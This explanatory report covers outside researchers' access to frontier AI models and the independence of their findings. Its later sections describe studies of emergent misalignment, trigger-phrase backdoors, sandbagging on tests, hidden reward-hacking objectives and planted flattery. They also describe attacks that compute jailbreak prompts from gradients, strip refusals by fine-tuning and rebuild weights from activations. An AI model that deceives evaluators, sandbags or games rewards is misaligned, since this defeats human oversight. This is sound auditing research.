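# Research access granted by AI developers, and how independent its findings are

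## What outside researchers can see of a model, and what makes a finding independent

Research access is permission for people outside an AI company to study its models. A few companies, known as developers, build nearly all of the strongest, or "frontier", models, and each decides what outsiders may see of its own. A university group that wants to know whether such a model deceives its users, or could help somebody make a weapon, cannot build a comparable model to study, so what it learns depends on what the developer shows it.

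Cost is the main reason few academic researchers build state-of-the-art models themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a state-of-the-art general-purpose model takes hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing power and staff, and that figure has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computing power in the cloud. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has a hand-picked list of 95 notable models from 2025, of which 87 came from industry and one from academia. Developers offered 45 of the 95 through a programming interface (API), which lets customers send text to a model and get text back while the model stays on the developer's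 servers. The leading companies also run more capable systems internally than the ones they make public.

### The levels of access

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, plus a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights, and a checkpoint is a copy of them saved at one moment in training. When somebody types a question, the computer turns the text into numbers and passes these through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results are called activations and, unlike the weights, change with every input. The final result is a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The system draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again.

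With **black-box access**, a researcher can only send inputs and read outputs. Anyone with a paid account has it once a model is public. Without it, no outsider can test what the model does when asked. Evaluators who get this access before release can find a dangerous ability in time to affect the decision to release. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It notes that the outputs are the behaviour users will meet and that the same test works on any model, whatever its internal design. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that nobody can sample more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends on how skilfully the evaluator prompts the model.

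Developers can add **extras** to this without opening up the model. One is token probabilities, usually given as logarithms, from which a researcher can tell how close the model came to saying something else. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful one-word answer once in 10,000 tries. A researcher who asks 100 times has a 99% chance of never seeing it (0.9999 to the power of 100). A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about 30,000 tries, but a researcher who can read that word's probability needs only one.

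Outside researchers may also get to read the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. This helps to show whether a poor test score reflects inability or "sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance when the model detects a test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that several outside organisations with direct access to the chain of thought identified cases of sandbagging or scheming that they might not have been able to detect without it. Ordinary customers cannot read this reasoning. OpenAI bills API users for reasoning tokens but does not show them the text, and Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* says that API users receive the reasoning of its Claude models in encrypted form. Some evaluators also get earlier checkpoints, which can show when in training a behaviour appeared, or a "helpful-only"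 version of the model that also answers harmful requests.

**Fine-tuning access** is permission to train the model further, either through the developer's interface or directly on the weights. A model that refuses a request may or may not be able to fulfil it. Developers add refusal training late in the process, and a short round of fine-tuning on a researcher's own examples can undo it and reveal any underlying ability. This gives a more reliable upper bound on what the model could do if misused, though careless fine-tuning may teach the ability instead of revealing it. Testing a helpful-only model answers part of the same question, but in that case the developer has decided which behaviours to leave unrestrained.

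Access at this level can also end quickly. In May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from January 6, 2027 its remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs. Eight days later, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down on the API, along with their fine-tuned versions. The reasons may be entirely commercial, but researchers will still be unable to repeat experiments on those models through the API.

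**White-box access** means that a researcher can inspect or alter the model's weights, activations and gradients. If *L* measures how far the model's output is from some target, and *w* is one weight, then the gradient ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which *L* changes as *w* changes. Training repeatedly replaces every weight *w* with *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* is a small step size, until *L* is low. A researcher with gradients can also keep the weights fixed and calculate which changes to the input would move the output most towards a harmful answer, whereas a black-box tester mostly has to guess.

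Access to activations also lets researchers study what happens inside a model when its output looks fine. They can fit a simple classifier, or probe, to the activations to test for a pattern associated with lying, for example, and then look for that pattern behind answers that read as honest. Finding it does not prove that the model uses the pattern to produce its answer, but it gives researchers a reason for suspicion that they could not get from the transcript alone.

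**Outside-the-box access**, a term from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), covers information about the model: training data, code, documents, internal test results and conversations with staff. It can establish whether a model solved a test or had been trained on the answers, which the weights alone will rarely reveal. This access can also be very limited. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI assured METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The assurance told METR something, but METR could not check it without the internal reports.

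Outside-the-box access is not simply a higher level of access than white-box access. Someone who downloads open weights, which a developer has published for anyone to use, can inspect every number in the model and still know almost nothing about how it was made. By Stanford HAI's count, developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

Writers also define the levels of access differently. Charnock and colleagues count the chain of thought as black-box access, and token probabilities and fine-tuning on one's own data as a middle level called grey-box. They sensibly treat time as a separate dimension. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations of a model, while the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A team can run its existing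 tests in a week, but can seldom build new ones or find out why an old one failed.

Developers have reasons to limit access besides avoiding bad news. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, gradients and activations make it easier to reconstruct the model, and a list of weaknesses in a safety filter is useful to an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks, for instance by letting evaluators run white-box tools on the developer's servers without releasing the weights.

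### Independent findings

A finding is independent if its content and publication would have been the same had the developer wanted a different result. For example, an evaluator might report that a new model cannot carry out a cyberattack on its own, as the developer hoped. The developer might instead have hoped that the model could, perhaps because it wanted to sell the model to security firms. If the evaluator would still have run the same tests, read the borderline transcripts the same way and published the same text, the finding is independent, even though the developer supplied the model and perhaps paid for the evaluation. If the developer would have asked for another round of testing, or the evaluator would have scored the doubtful cases more generously, the finding is not independent.

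Other definitions depend on the evaluator's situation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent when evaluators can choose methods, interpret results and communicate them without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. It also requires that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. Under this definition, a provider's credits give an evaluator only partial control because the provider can withdraw them, while a philanthropic grant counts as the evaluator's own for as long as it runs.

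Adan and colleagues applied their scheme to twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the infrastructure never reached more than partial independence. This result is weaker than it sounds because their measure of independence already includes whether evaluators can test a model aggressively without risking their access, so anyone who borrows infrastructure scores lower from the start. The study documents how common dependence is, but it doesn't show whether dependence changed what any of the projects reported, which the counterfactual test is meant to check.

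The counterfactual test can't be run directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had wanted something else. The evidence has to be indirect, such as contract terms, what happened to unwelcome results, and comparisons between researchers who depend on a developer and researchers who don't.

Independence is also different from accuracy. A report that the developer commissioned, paid for and edited can be correct, and the editing may have made it more accurate, since the company's engineers know things about the model that outsiders don't. A professor who queries a public model through an ordinary account is independent of the developer, but may wrongly conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability because the prompts were poor or a filter blocked the answers.

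Deeper access and independence can conflict. The professor with the ordinary account is close to fully independent but sees the least. To see more, a researcher usually has to sign an agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers typically grant deeper access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published treat the outputs of its unreleased models as confidential and require an assessor to obtain written approval before publishing. So the access that makes a finding more likely to be right often comes with terms that make its independence harder to establish. But access can also support independence, because an evaluator who can inspect internal test results has less need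 to trust the company's account of them.

### How a developer can affect a finding

A developer can influence outside research in three ways: by choosing who studies what, by reviewing the text before publication, and by paying for the work. Each can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

A company first influences outside research when it chooses which researchers get access, and this influence is the hardest to detect. A company that can support only a few outside projects will sensibly pick people whose earlier work its own staff found useful, so questions its staff never thought of go unasked. The resulting papers may be biased as a group even if each one is sound.

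Prepublication review is the developer's right to read a report before release and to ask for or require changes. OpenAI says that it reviews and approves assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. These are ordinary aims, but even an honest reviewer checks passages more carefully when they look wrong. To an employee of the company, those will more often be the critical passages, so the review is more likely to correct mistakes that hurt the company than mistakes in its favor.

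OpenAI offers to compensate all of its outside assessors, in cash or in API credits (prepaid use of its models), though some decline. The company states that payment never depends on the result, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract can still decide several close judgement calls slightly in the developer's favour without noticing. Free access can create the same pressure if the developer can end it. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the industry's hold on AI research, for the argument that such dependence compromises findings even when nobody censors anything. The size of this effect among AI evaluators is much less clear. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which concerns outside bodies that would check AI companies, draws on research on bias in financial auditing and calls for similar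 studies of AI evaluators.

### Four views of how to arrange access

People who accept all of this still disagree about the remedy. Supporters of developer access programmes would let the company keep choosing which researchers get access, but have it offer them more, through credits, fine-tuning and special models. Others would place evaluators inside the company, with rights to systems, documents and staff agreed before the work starts, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes. A third group wants researchers to need less permission, and favours a safe harbor, a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans. Brundage and colleagues support limiting this protection to researchers who follow established good practice. The most demanding view is that access should be a right that the developer cannot withdraw. *Key Institutional Considerations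 for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* goes part of the way, recommending that legislators require companies to give evaluators the information they need, and let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information.

Casper and colleagues claim in the title of their paper that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. If they are right, a safe harbor for people who query public models would produce independent findings with large gaps, and a legal right of access would be of little use unless it covered the weights and the documents. If querying catches most of what matters, researchers can do without much of the access that only a developer can grant, and they have less reason to accept a developer's terms.

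## The case for developer access programmes: credits, fine-tuning and open weights

An access programme is a developer's scheme for giving chosen researchers credits, models or special permissions. Developers argue that these schemes let researchers with little money study models they could not otherwise afford, while the company keeps the means to stop misuse. OpenAI says it especially wants to subsidise people with limited financial and institutional resources. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic describing its scheme for safety researchers as a way to "lower the barrier to entry".

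The risk of misuse depends on where the model runs. A researcher with credits sends prompts to the company's servers, where filters can block them and staff can investigate suspicious patterns and suspend the account. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the company can do none of this. Users can then remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Academics who use the ordinary product add almost no risk beyond what paying customers already pose, and they are cheap to support. Anthropic says it refuses special models and usage policy exemptions to scientists on free credits because the programme has many applicants and exceptions would make it hard to sustain.

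There is some evidence that access determines what gets studied at all. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, which combined a review of published papers with interviews of AI researchers, found that some researchers had dropped whole lines of work because they could not get suitable models. The dropped work included studies of behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems.

### The programmes in late 2026

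OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives up to $1,000 in API credits, which last 12 months and work on any of its public models. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must be affiliated with a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research, in a country where OpenAI sells its API. Staff decide on applications four times a year, checking that the applicant is genuine and that the proposal fits the programme's priorities. These include alignment (whether a model pursues the aims people intend), fairness, robustness, misuse and effects on society. OpenAI also lists how its models work mechanistically, but credits do little to help researchers study this because they don't give access to the weights or activations.

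Recipients must follow the standard usage policies, and a safety researcher whose account is closed by mistake has to appeal through the help centre. The terms place few restrictions on publication. In its 2022 sharing and publication policy, OpenAI welcomed papers about its API and made advance notice to the company optional.

Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program is narrower. It offers free credits for work on safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority, and staff review applications on the first Monday of each month. The credits do not cover Anthropic's nonpublic or experimental models. Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades developers on what they disclose, quotes a description of the programme that does not state the amount of credit. The centre gave Anthropic full marks for explaining how researchers get credits. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report*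 withheld the point from OpenAI for not disclosing its selection criteria. The tests in OpenAI's FAQ are so broad that a rejected applicant would learn little from them.

The Anthropic Fellows Program provides much more funding through a closer arrangement. It gives engineers and researchers a company mentor and about $15,000 a month for computing to work on questions that Anthropic ranks highly. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and Anthropic says over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship.

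The Gemini Academic Program, Google's scheme for universities, offers credits and higher rate limits (caps on the number of requests a user may send in a given time). According to Google's page *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*, faculty, staff and PhD students in supported countries can apply. A June 2026 copy of the page at Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that archives developers' documentation, describes a monthly review and lists favoured topics, with evaluations and benchmarks at the top, but does not state how much credit is available. Google reserves the right to remove access and credits at its discretion, so a group conducting an unflattering study has no assurance that it can finish.

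The newest scheme is Kimi for Science, from Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. Applications opened on November 27 and the first deadline is December 8, according to *月之暗面宣布Kimi科研支持计划开放申请* (2026), a notice in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Successful applicants get technical support, early access to new models and up to $20,000 in credits, or about 7 billion tokens by Kimi's own conversion. The amount of credit depends on the needs of the research and the outcome of the review. The first round is for the natural sciences, engineering and related fields, so research into whether Kimi deceives its users may not qualify.

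The largest American grants also go to scientists who work with a model rather than people who study the model itself. In the second half of 2026 Anthropic raised the maximum for its AI for Science programme to $50,000 per project, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*, though an older help page still gives $20,000 over six months. It selects projects on scientific merit, potential impact and feasibility, and screens proposals for biological risk. Anthropic has also opened 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for laboratories, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a similar offer to faculty and postdocs in seven fields. These subscriptions are useful to working scientists, but much less useful to somebody who needs to run the same test 10,000 times and control every setting.

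A developer can also share data that no outsider could buy or download. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three groups study how people use Claude: a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and the nonprofit evaluator METR. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), each group wrote its own questions, Claude answered them for roughly 250,000 conversations, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves.

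The contracts let the groups publish inconvenient results, and limited Anthropic's review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. But the method had a weakness. Anthropic's own staff reword such questions many times over several weeks, because a badly phrased one can put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody can read the conversations to catch the error. The outside groups could not do this, since every new batch of results needed a privacy review. They tested their questions on a public set of chats instead, and some that had worked there gave misleading categories on the real data. Still, nobody outside the company could have done the study without its cooperation, and this seems to me a better argument for access programmes than any of the credit schemes.

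### How long the money lasts

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Dividing a grant by that figure gives the number of days an outside researcher could use AI at the same rate.

| Programme | Largest grant | Days at $2,400 a day |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Researcher Access Program | $1,000 | 0.4 |
| Anthropic, External Researcher Access Program | no sum stated | unknown |
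| Google, Gemini Academic Program | no sum stated | unknown |
| Moonshot, Kimi for Science | $20,000 | 8.3 |
| Anthropic, AI for Science | $50,000 | 20.8 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | about $15,000 a month | 6.3 a month |

In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI measured how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, programs that write and run code on their own. At their rate of use, OpenAI's grant to an outsider would run out after three hours and twenty minutes of an eight-hour day. The gap is widening because the researchers' use is growing while the grants have fixed ceilings. If their total use kept doubling monthly for another three months, $20,000 would last them about one day, though growth that fast rarely continues for long.

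The comparison understates how far the programmes' credits go, for two reasons. Each grant buys tokens at its own company's prices, so $20,000 of Kimi credits will last longer than eight days if Kimi charges less for the same work. More importantly, a researcher who studies a model's answers needs far fewer tokens than one who has agents writing code all day. Asking a model 1,000 questions ten times each, at 2,000 tokens per question and answer, takes 20 million tokens. At the price implied by Kimi's conversion, about $2.86 per million tokens, that test would cost $57. A $1,000 grant would pay for 17 such tests, or for one if the price were ten times higher.

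Credits make frontier models affordable for people with small budgets if their research consists of asking the models questions. They help much less with research on agents, where one attempt at a task can run for hours. Safety researchers now most need results on agents. Credits are also funding from the company under study, whatever they are spent on.

### Fine-tuning through an interface

Fine-tuning lets a researcher change a model and see what happens. To fine-tune through a developer's interface, the researcher uploads a file of example conversations, each with a request and the answer the model should learn to give, then picks a base model and perhaps a few settings, such as the number of training passes through the file. The company checks the examples against its policies and runs the training on its own machines. The researcher receives a record of how the error fell during training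 and the name of a new model, which can be queried like any other.

The new weights stay on the company's servers. The researcher usually does not learn which weights the training changed, exactly how it changed them, or what filters the company has put around the finished model. If the new model behaves strangely, the researcher can document the behaviour but cannot examine the model's internals to find the cause, or rule out some detail of the company's method as the cause.

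Even so, researchers have used the interface to make one of the best-known findings in AI safety. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's interface to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. In each, a user asked for help with a program and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The team then asked the fine-tuned model questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as dangerous advice or the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

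The controls make the study convincing. The team trained another copy on secure code, and it stayed well behaved. They trained a third on the same insecure code, but in this data the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, and this copy hardly changed either. So the flawed code alone did not cause the effect. The authors suggest that the apparent intention behind the code did, because a model that learns to harm a user secretly in one narrow task may learn something more general about what kind of assistant it is. They also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so an evaluator who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

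This is a strong example for the developers' case. Outsiders found a serious problem with a commercial product through its ordinary interface and published it. It also shows that such access can end. OpenAI has since closed fine-tuning to newcomers, as the previous section described, so a group starting today could not run the original experiment. The group could not easily move to Claude either, because Anthropic's help page lists fine-tuning only as a preview through Amazon's cloud service, and the AI for Science credits do not cover it.

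### Open weights

Other researchers can still repeat parts of this work because some models have open weights. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in several models that anyone can download, though it was weaker than in GPT-4o. Among these, it was clearest in a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Within months, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips instead of code. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop.

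In a companion paper, the same group found a direction (a particular pattern of numbers) in the activations that separated the misaligned model from the original. When they removed it, most of the misalignment disappeared. This experiment requires access to the model's weights, which a fine-tuning interface doesn't provide. OpenAI's researchers, who had that access, reported a similar result in GPT-4o that year.

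A researcher with open weights can train the model by any method, keep it indefinitely and give colleagues an identical copy. No company sees the prompts or can close the account, and if the model reasons before answering, the researcher can read all of its reasoning. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay told Scientific American that "open weight" is not the same as "open source", because an open-source release should also include enough code and information for outsiders to study and modify the system. Moonshot partly met this standard in July 2026, when it published a technical report and parts of its software along with the weights of Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

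Size is a more practical obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, as 每日经济新闻 reported at its launch. Even at half a byte each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so storing them alone would require 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The typical academic in the survey that Allen and Taufer cite could use about four GPUs. Most university groups will therefore study smaller open models, rent hardware, or query Kimi K3 through Moonshot's servers, which again requires credits.

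The best open models also trail the best closed ones by some months, though the gap can narrow suddenly. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Anthropic's Claude Fable until early 2027. The Decoder placed Kimi K3 close to Fable 5 on popular benchmarks, but by November Anthropic had released Fable 5.2.

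A lag of a few months hardly matters for studying the basic mechanism of emergent misalignment, since even tiny models show the effect, but it matters a great deal for testing whether the newest model can hack into a bank. Betley and colleagues saw a weaker effect in open models, so a researcher who learns from an open model that something happens may still need the closed one to learn how often it happens there.

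### Models outside every ordinary programme

Some models are unavailable even to people with credits. When Anthropic first offered its Mythos model, it said the model was too dangerous for the general public because it was so skilled at finding security holes. By June 2026, about 200 organisations in industries such as power, healthcare and communications had access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The current version, Claude Mythos 5.2, is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

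This is a sensible way to limit misuse, but it restricts what outsiders can test. If Fable 5.2 fails to design an attack, a researcher with credits cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguards blocked it. Running the same test on Mythos would show which. The safeguards affect even scientists with Anthropic's largest grants. For now, Anthropic limits those working in biology and chemistry to its less capable Opus models, because the Fable models block professional questions in those fields. It has enrolled the first participants in a separate scheme, set up with the US government, that will give life scientists access to Mythos.

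Anthropic says it reserves nonpublic models for a very small number of partners who test them before release. Such partners see more than credit holders do, but not everything. OpenAI reported in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, that the deepest access any outside tester had to its o3 model was to an unfiltered version without the usual training to refuse. It did not select the options for unrestricted fine-tuning or for direct access to activations and weights. Credit holders cannot read hidden chains of thought, since credits pay only for the ordinary service.

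A model can also become unavailable while researchers are studying it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop supplying certain models to foreign users without a licence, and the company withdrew Fable 5 from the public entirely. Fortune reported that the order came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* noted that some organisations in Anthropic's closed cybersecurity programme could still use an earlier version of Mythos. The controls were temporary, but an academic in Paris halfway through an experiment on Fable 5 would have had to stop, even with a grant of credits.

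Ordinary retirements are more common, and here a programme can help. When Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude 3 Opus from its API, it kept the model available to researchers through the External Researcher Access Program. *Economics of Claude 3 inference* welcomed the decision but reported that researchers doubted whether the added application step was useful. To repeat an earlier experiment on the model, they would have to describe the project to Anthropic and wait for its staff to approve it.

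## The case that querying a model is not enough, and the experiments that test it

Access programmes mostly offer credits, which buy only queries. Casper and colleagues made the first full case that queries are not enough for a rigorous audit. Google had argued the opposite to lawmakers in 2021, when the European Union was drafting its AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

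### What outputs leave out

Casper and colleagues argue that testers can prove a model is able to fail by finding one harmful answer, but can't rule out failure from any finite number of harmless answers without assuming something about the inputs they didn't try. Testers have to guess which inputs matter, and some failures occur only on inputs they would have little reason to try. A backdoor, for instance, is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Casper and colleagues cite research in which black-box methods were unreliable at finding both backdoors and the inputs that break a model's refusals.

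Someone who queries a commercial service tests the model and its filters together, and cannot study them separately. Charnock and colleagues note that rate limits can also stop evaluators from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result.

Good black-box results can be misleading. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to handle those cases without fixing the faulty reasoning behind them. Asking the model to explain itself does not help much, because the reasons language models give for their decisions often differ from what produced those decisions. Black-box access also makes flaws harder to fix. A tester who has only outputs can give the developer little more than a list of bad examples to train on, and a little fine-tuning can undo that training.

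The asymmetry remains even when an auditor can inspect a large model's internals, because nobody can yet read them well enough to rule a behaviour out. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that thorough analysis has so far covered only simple tasks. Deeper access gives an auditor more ways to look and, if Casper and colleagues are right, better odds of finding something. That claim is weaker than their paper's title suggests, but it can be tested.

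### What internals and documents add

Calculating an attack from gradients is easiest with images, because every pixel can change by a tiny amount and the gradient shows which way to change it. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so attacks on language models use the gradient to shortlist promising substitutions and then try them. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and a person would almost never find them by hand.

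Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating them on a model with open weights and then trying them on the closed models. Casper and colleagues take this as evidence of how useful gradients are, which is fair. But it also shows that outsiders can get part of the benefit without the developer's permission if a similar enough open model exists.

An auditor with access to a model's activations can alter them directly instead of searching for a prompt that makes the model misbehave. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes some failures easier to find, because activations represent concepts at a higher level than individual words do. In image models, robustness to attacks on activations has correlated with robustness to ordinary attacks. Researchers were still studying this in language models when Casper and colleagues wrote.

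They illustrate the value of interpretability, the study of how a model's internals produce its behaviour, with an auditor who worries that a model tells conservatives one thing and liberals another. An auditor with black-box access can collect answers and look for a slant. One who can also see the model's activations can train a classifier to tell from them which kind of user the model is talking to. If no classifier can do this, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics internally and so can't be adjusting its answers to them. This would be better evidence than many even-handed answers, but it depends on the quality of the classifier, since a failed search may just mean that the auditor looked for the wrong kind of pattern.

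Fine-tuning tests matter most when a model's weights may leak or its developer lets customers fine-tune it, because other people can then bring back the abilities that safety training hid.

None of this shows how the model was made, so Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, data and code. Code saves auditors from having to rediscover the settings for fine-tuning a large model, which the developer's engineers may have spent weeks or months finding. Documents on methods point to likely faults. For example, if the people who supplied the training examples came from one narrow group, the auditor knows which social biases to test for. Internal test results show what the developer has already checked and how it responded to any problems. Training data may contain faults too, and audits of widely used datasets have found hateful and child-abuse-related content that nobody had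 noticed before.

### Protecting the developer's secrets

One objection to deeper access is that it creates more ways for a model to leak, which would hurt the company, and also the public if criminals got hold of a dangerous model. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks.

The auditor can send code to the developer's servers, which run it on the model and return the results, so the weights never leave those servers. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box access". In one variant, the auditor gets a mock model and mock data to develop the tests on, then submits the finished tests to run on the real ones.

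Deciding which results may go back to the auditor is harder. Returning a small part of the weights is probably harmless, but returning less obviously sensitive outputs may not be. A typical layer multiplies a grid of weights *W* by a list of incoming activations *x*. An auditor who records both *x* and *Wx* for as many independent inputs as *x* has entries can solve for *W* with ordinary linear algebra. Each request seems harmless alone, but together they reveal the layer's weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for developers to object to a particular request and get a ruling.

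The physical option is a secure room at the developer's site, where auditors have full access but can't take anything away. Nuclear inspections are a precedent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Working on-site is also faster and more flexible than working through an interface. For legal safeguards, Casper and colleagues look to financial auditing, which has confidentiality clauses, agreed terms of engagement and laws against conflicts of interest. They note that employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another and staff take their knowledge with them. But they are unsure whether a company could enforce its rules on outsiders as reliably as on employees without help from the law.

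Designing an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure was still an open research problem in 2024. Even so, the objection about leaks mainly concerns where auditors should work and how much protection costs, and it doesn't affect whether they would find more.

### Blind audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers can test whether querying a model is enough to find its flaws by planting one and seeing which auditors detect it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score from whatever grades the model, whether or not the work deserves it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

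So auditors can sometimes find a hidden objective. But four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill, and nobody can rerun the exercise with people who know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It solved the same game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many investigators in parallel with the same tools and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%, so organising the work differently more than tripled it.

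*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. One team prepared five models, three honest and two that deliberately underperformed on certain tests ("sandbaggers"). A second team of three or four people had to say which were which. In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and fit probes to the activations. It identified one sandbagger, missed the other and labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers.

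In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but classified only two of the five models correctly, up from one. Tossing a coin for each model would do at least that well about four times out of five. The improvement is also weak evidence that training access helps, because the team had by then spent longer with the same models.

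The results for each technique are more informative than the score. Transcripts and prompting misled the team because honest models with odd habits looked suspicious. Probes detected deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks, but they also gave false alarms. Training worked best. After training on a single correct worked example from the relevant test, every sandbagging model performed at its full level. Some honest models also improved, so training was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it had been there. Removing it may be enough for a developer who only wants to know how capable a model is. In an earlier practice game, where the first team had made only a token effort to hide anything, transcripts and prompts were mostly enough, although one sandbagging model went undetected.

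#### When prompting beats interpretability

*AuditBench* is a much larger experiment, and its results are less favourable to Casper and colleagues' argument. Sheshadri and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at Anthropic or belong to its fellows programme, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. An AI investigator could always chat with the target model and usually had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on every model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

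| What the investigator could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus direct control over the text the model continues | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same control, plus a helper model that writes many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

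The three best tools were all black-box. One white-box tool, which used the model's internals, did worse than plain chat because the altered model output false confessions that the investigator then pursued. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points on the two groups with the best defences against questioning.

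One planted behaviour was giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. Plain chat rarely uncovered it, and no white-box tool helped. But when the investigator made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator found the favouritism this way in 15 of 16 runs on one group of models and 14 of 16 on another. Another planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. On one group of models, the investigator found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a white-box tool that sorts activations into recognisable themes, and 15 with a good black-box tool.

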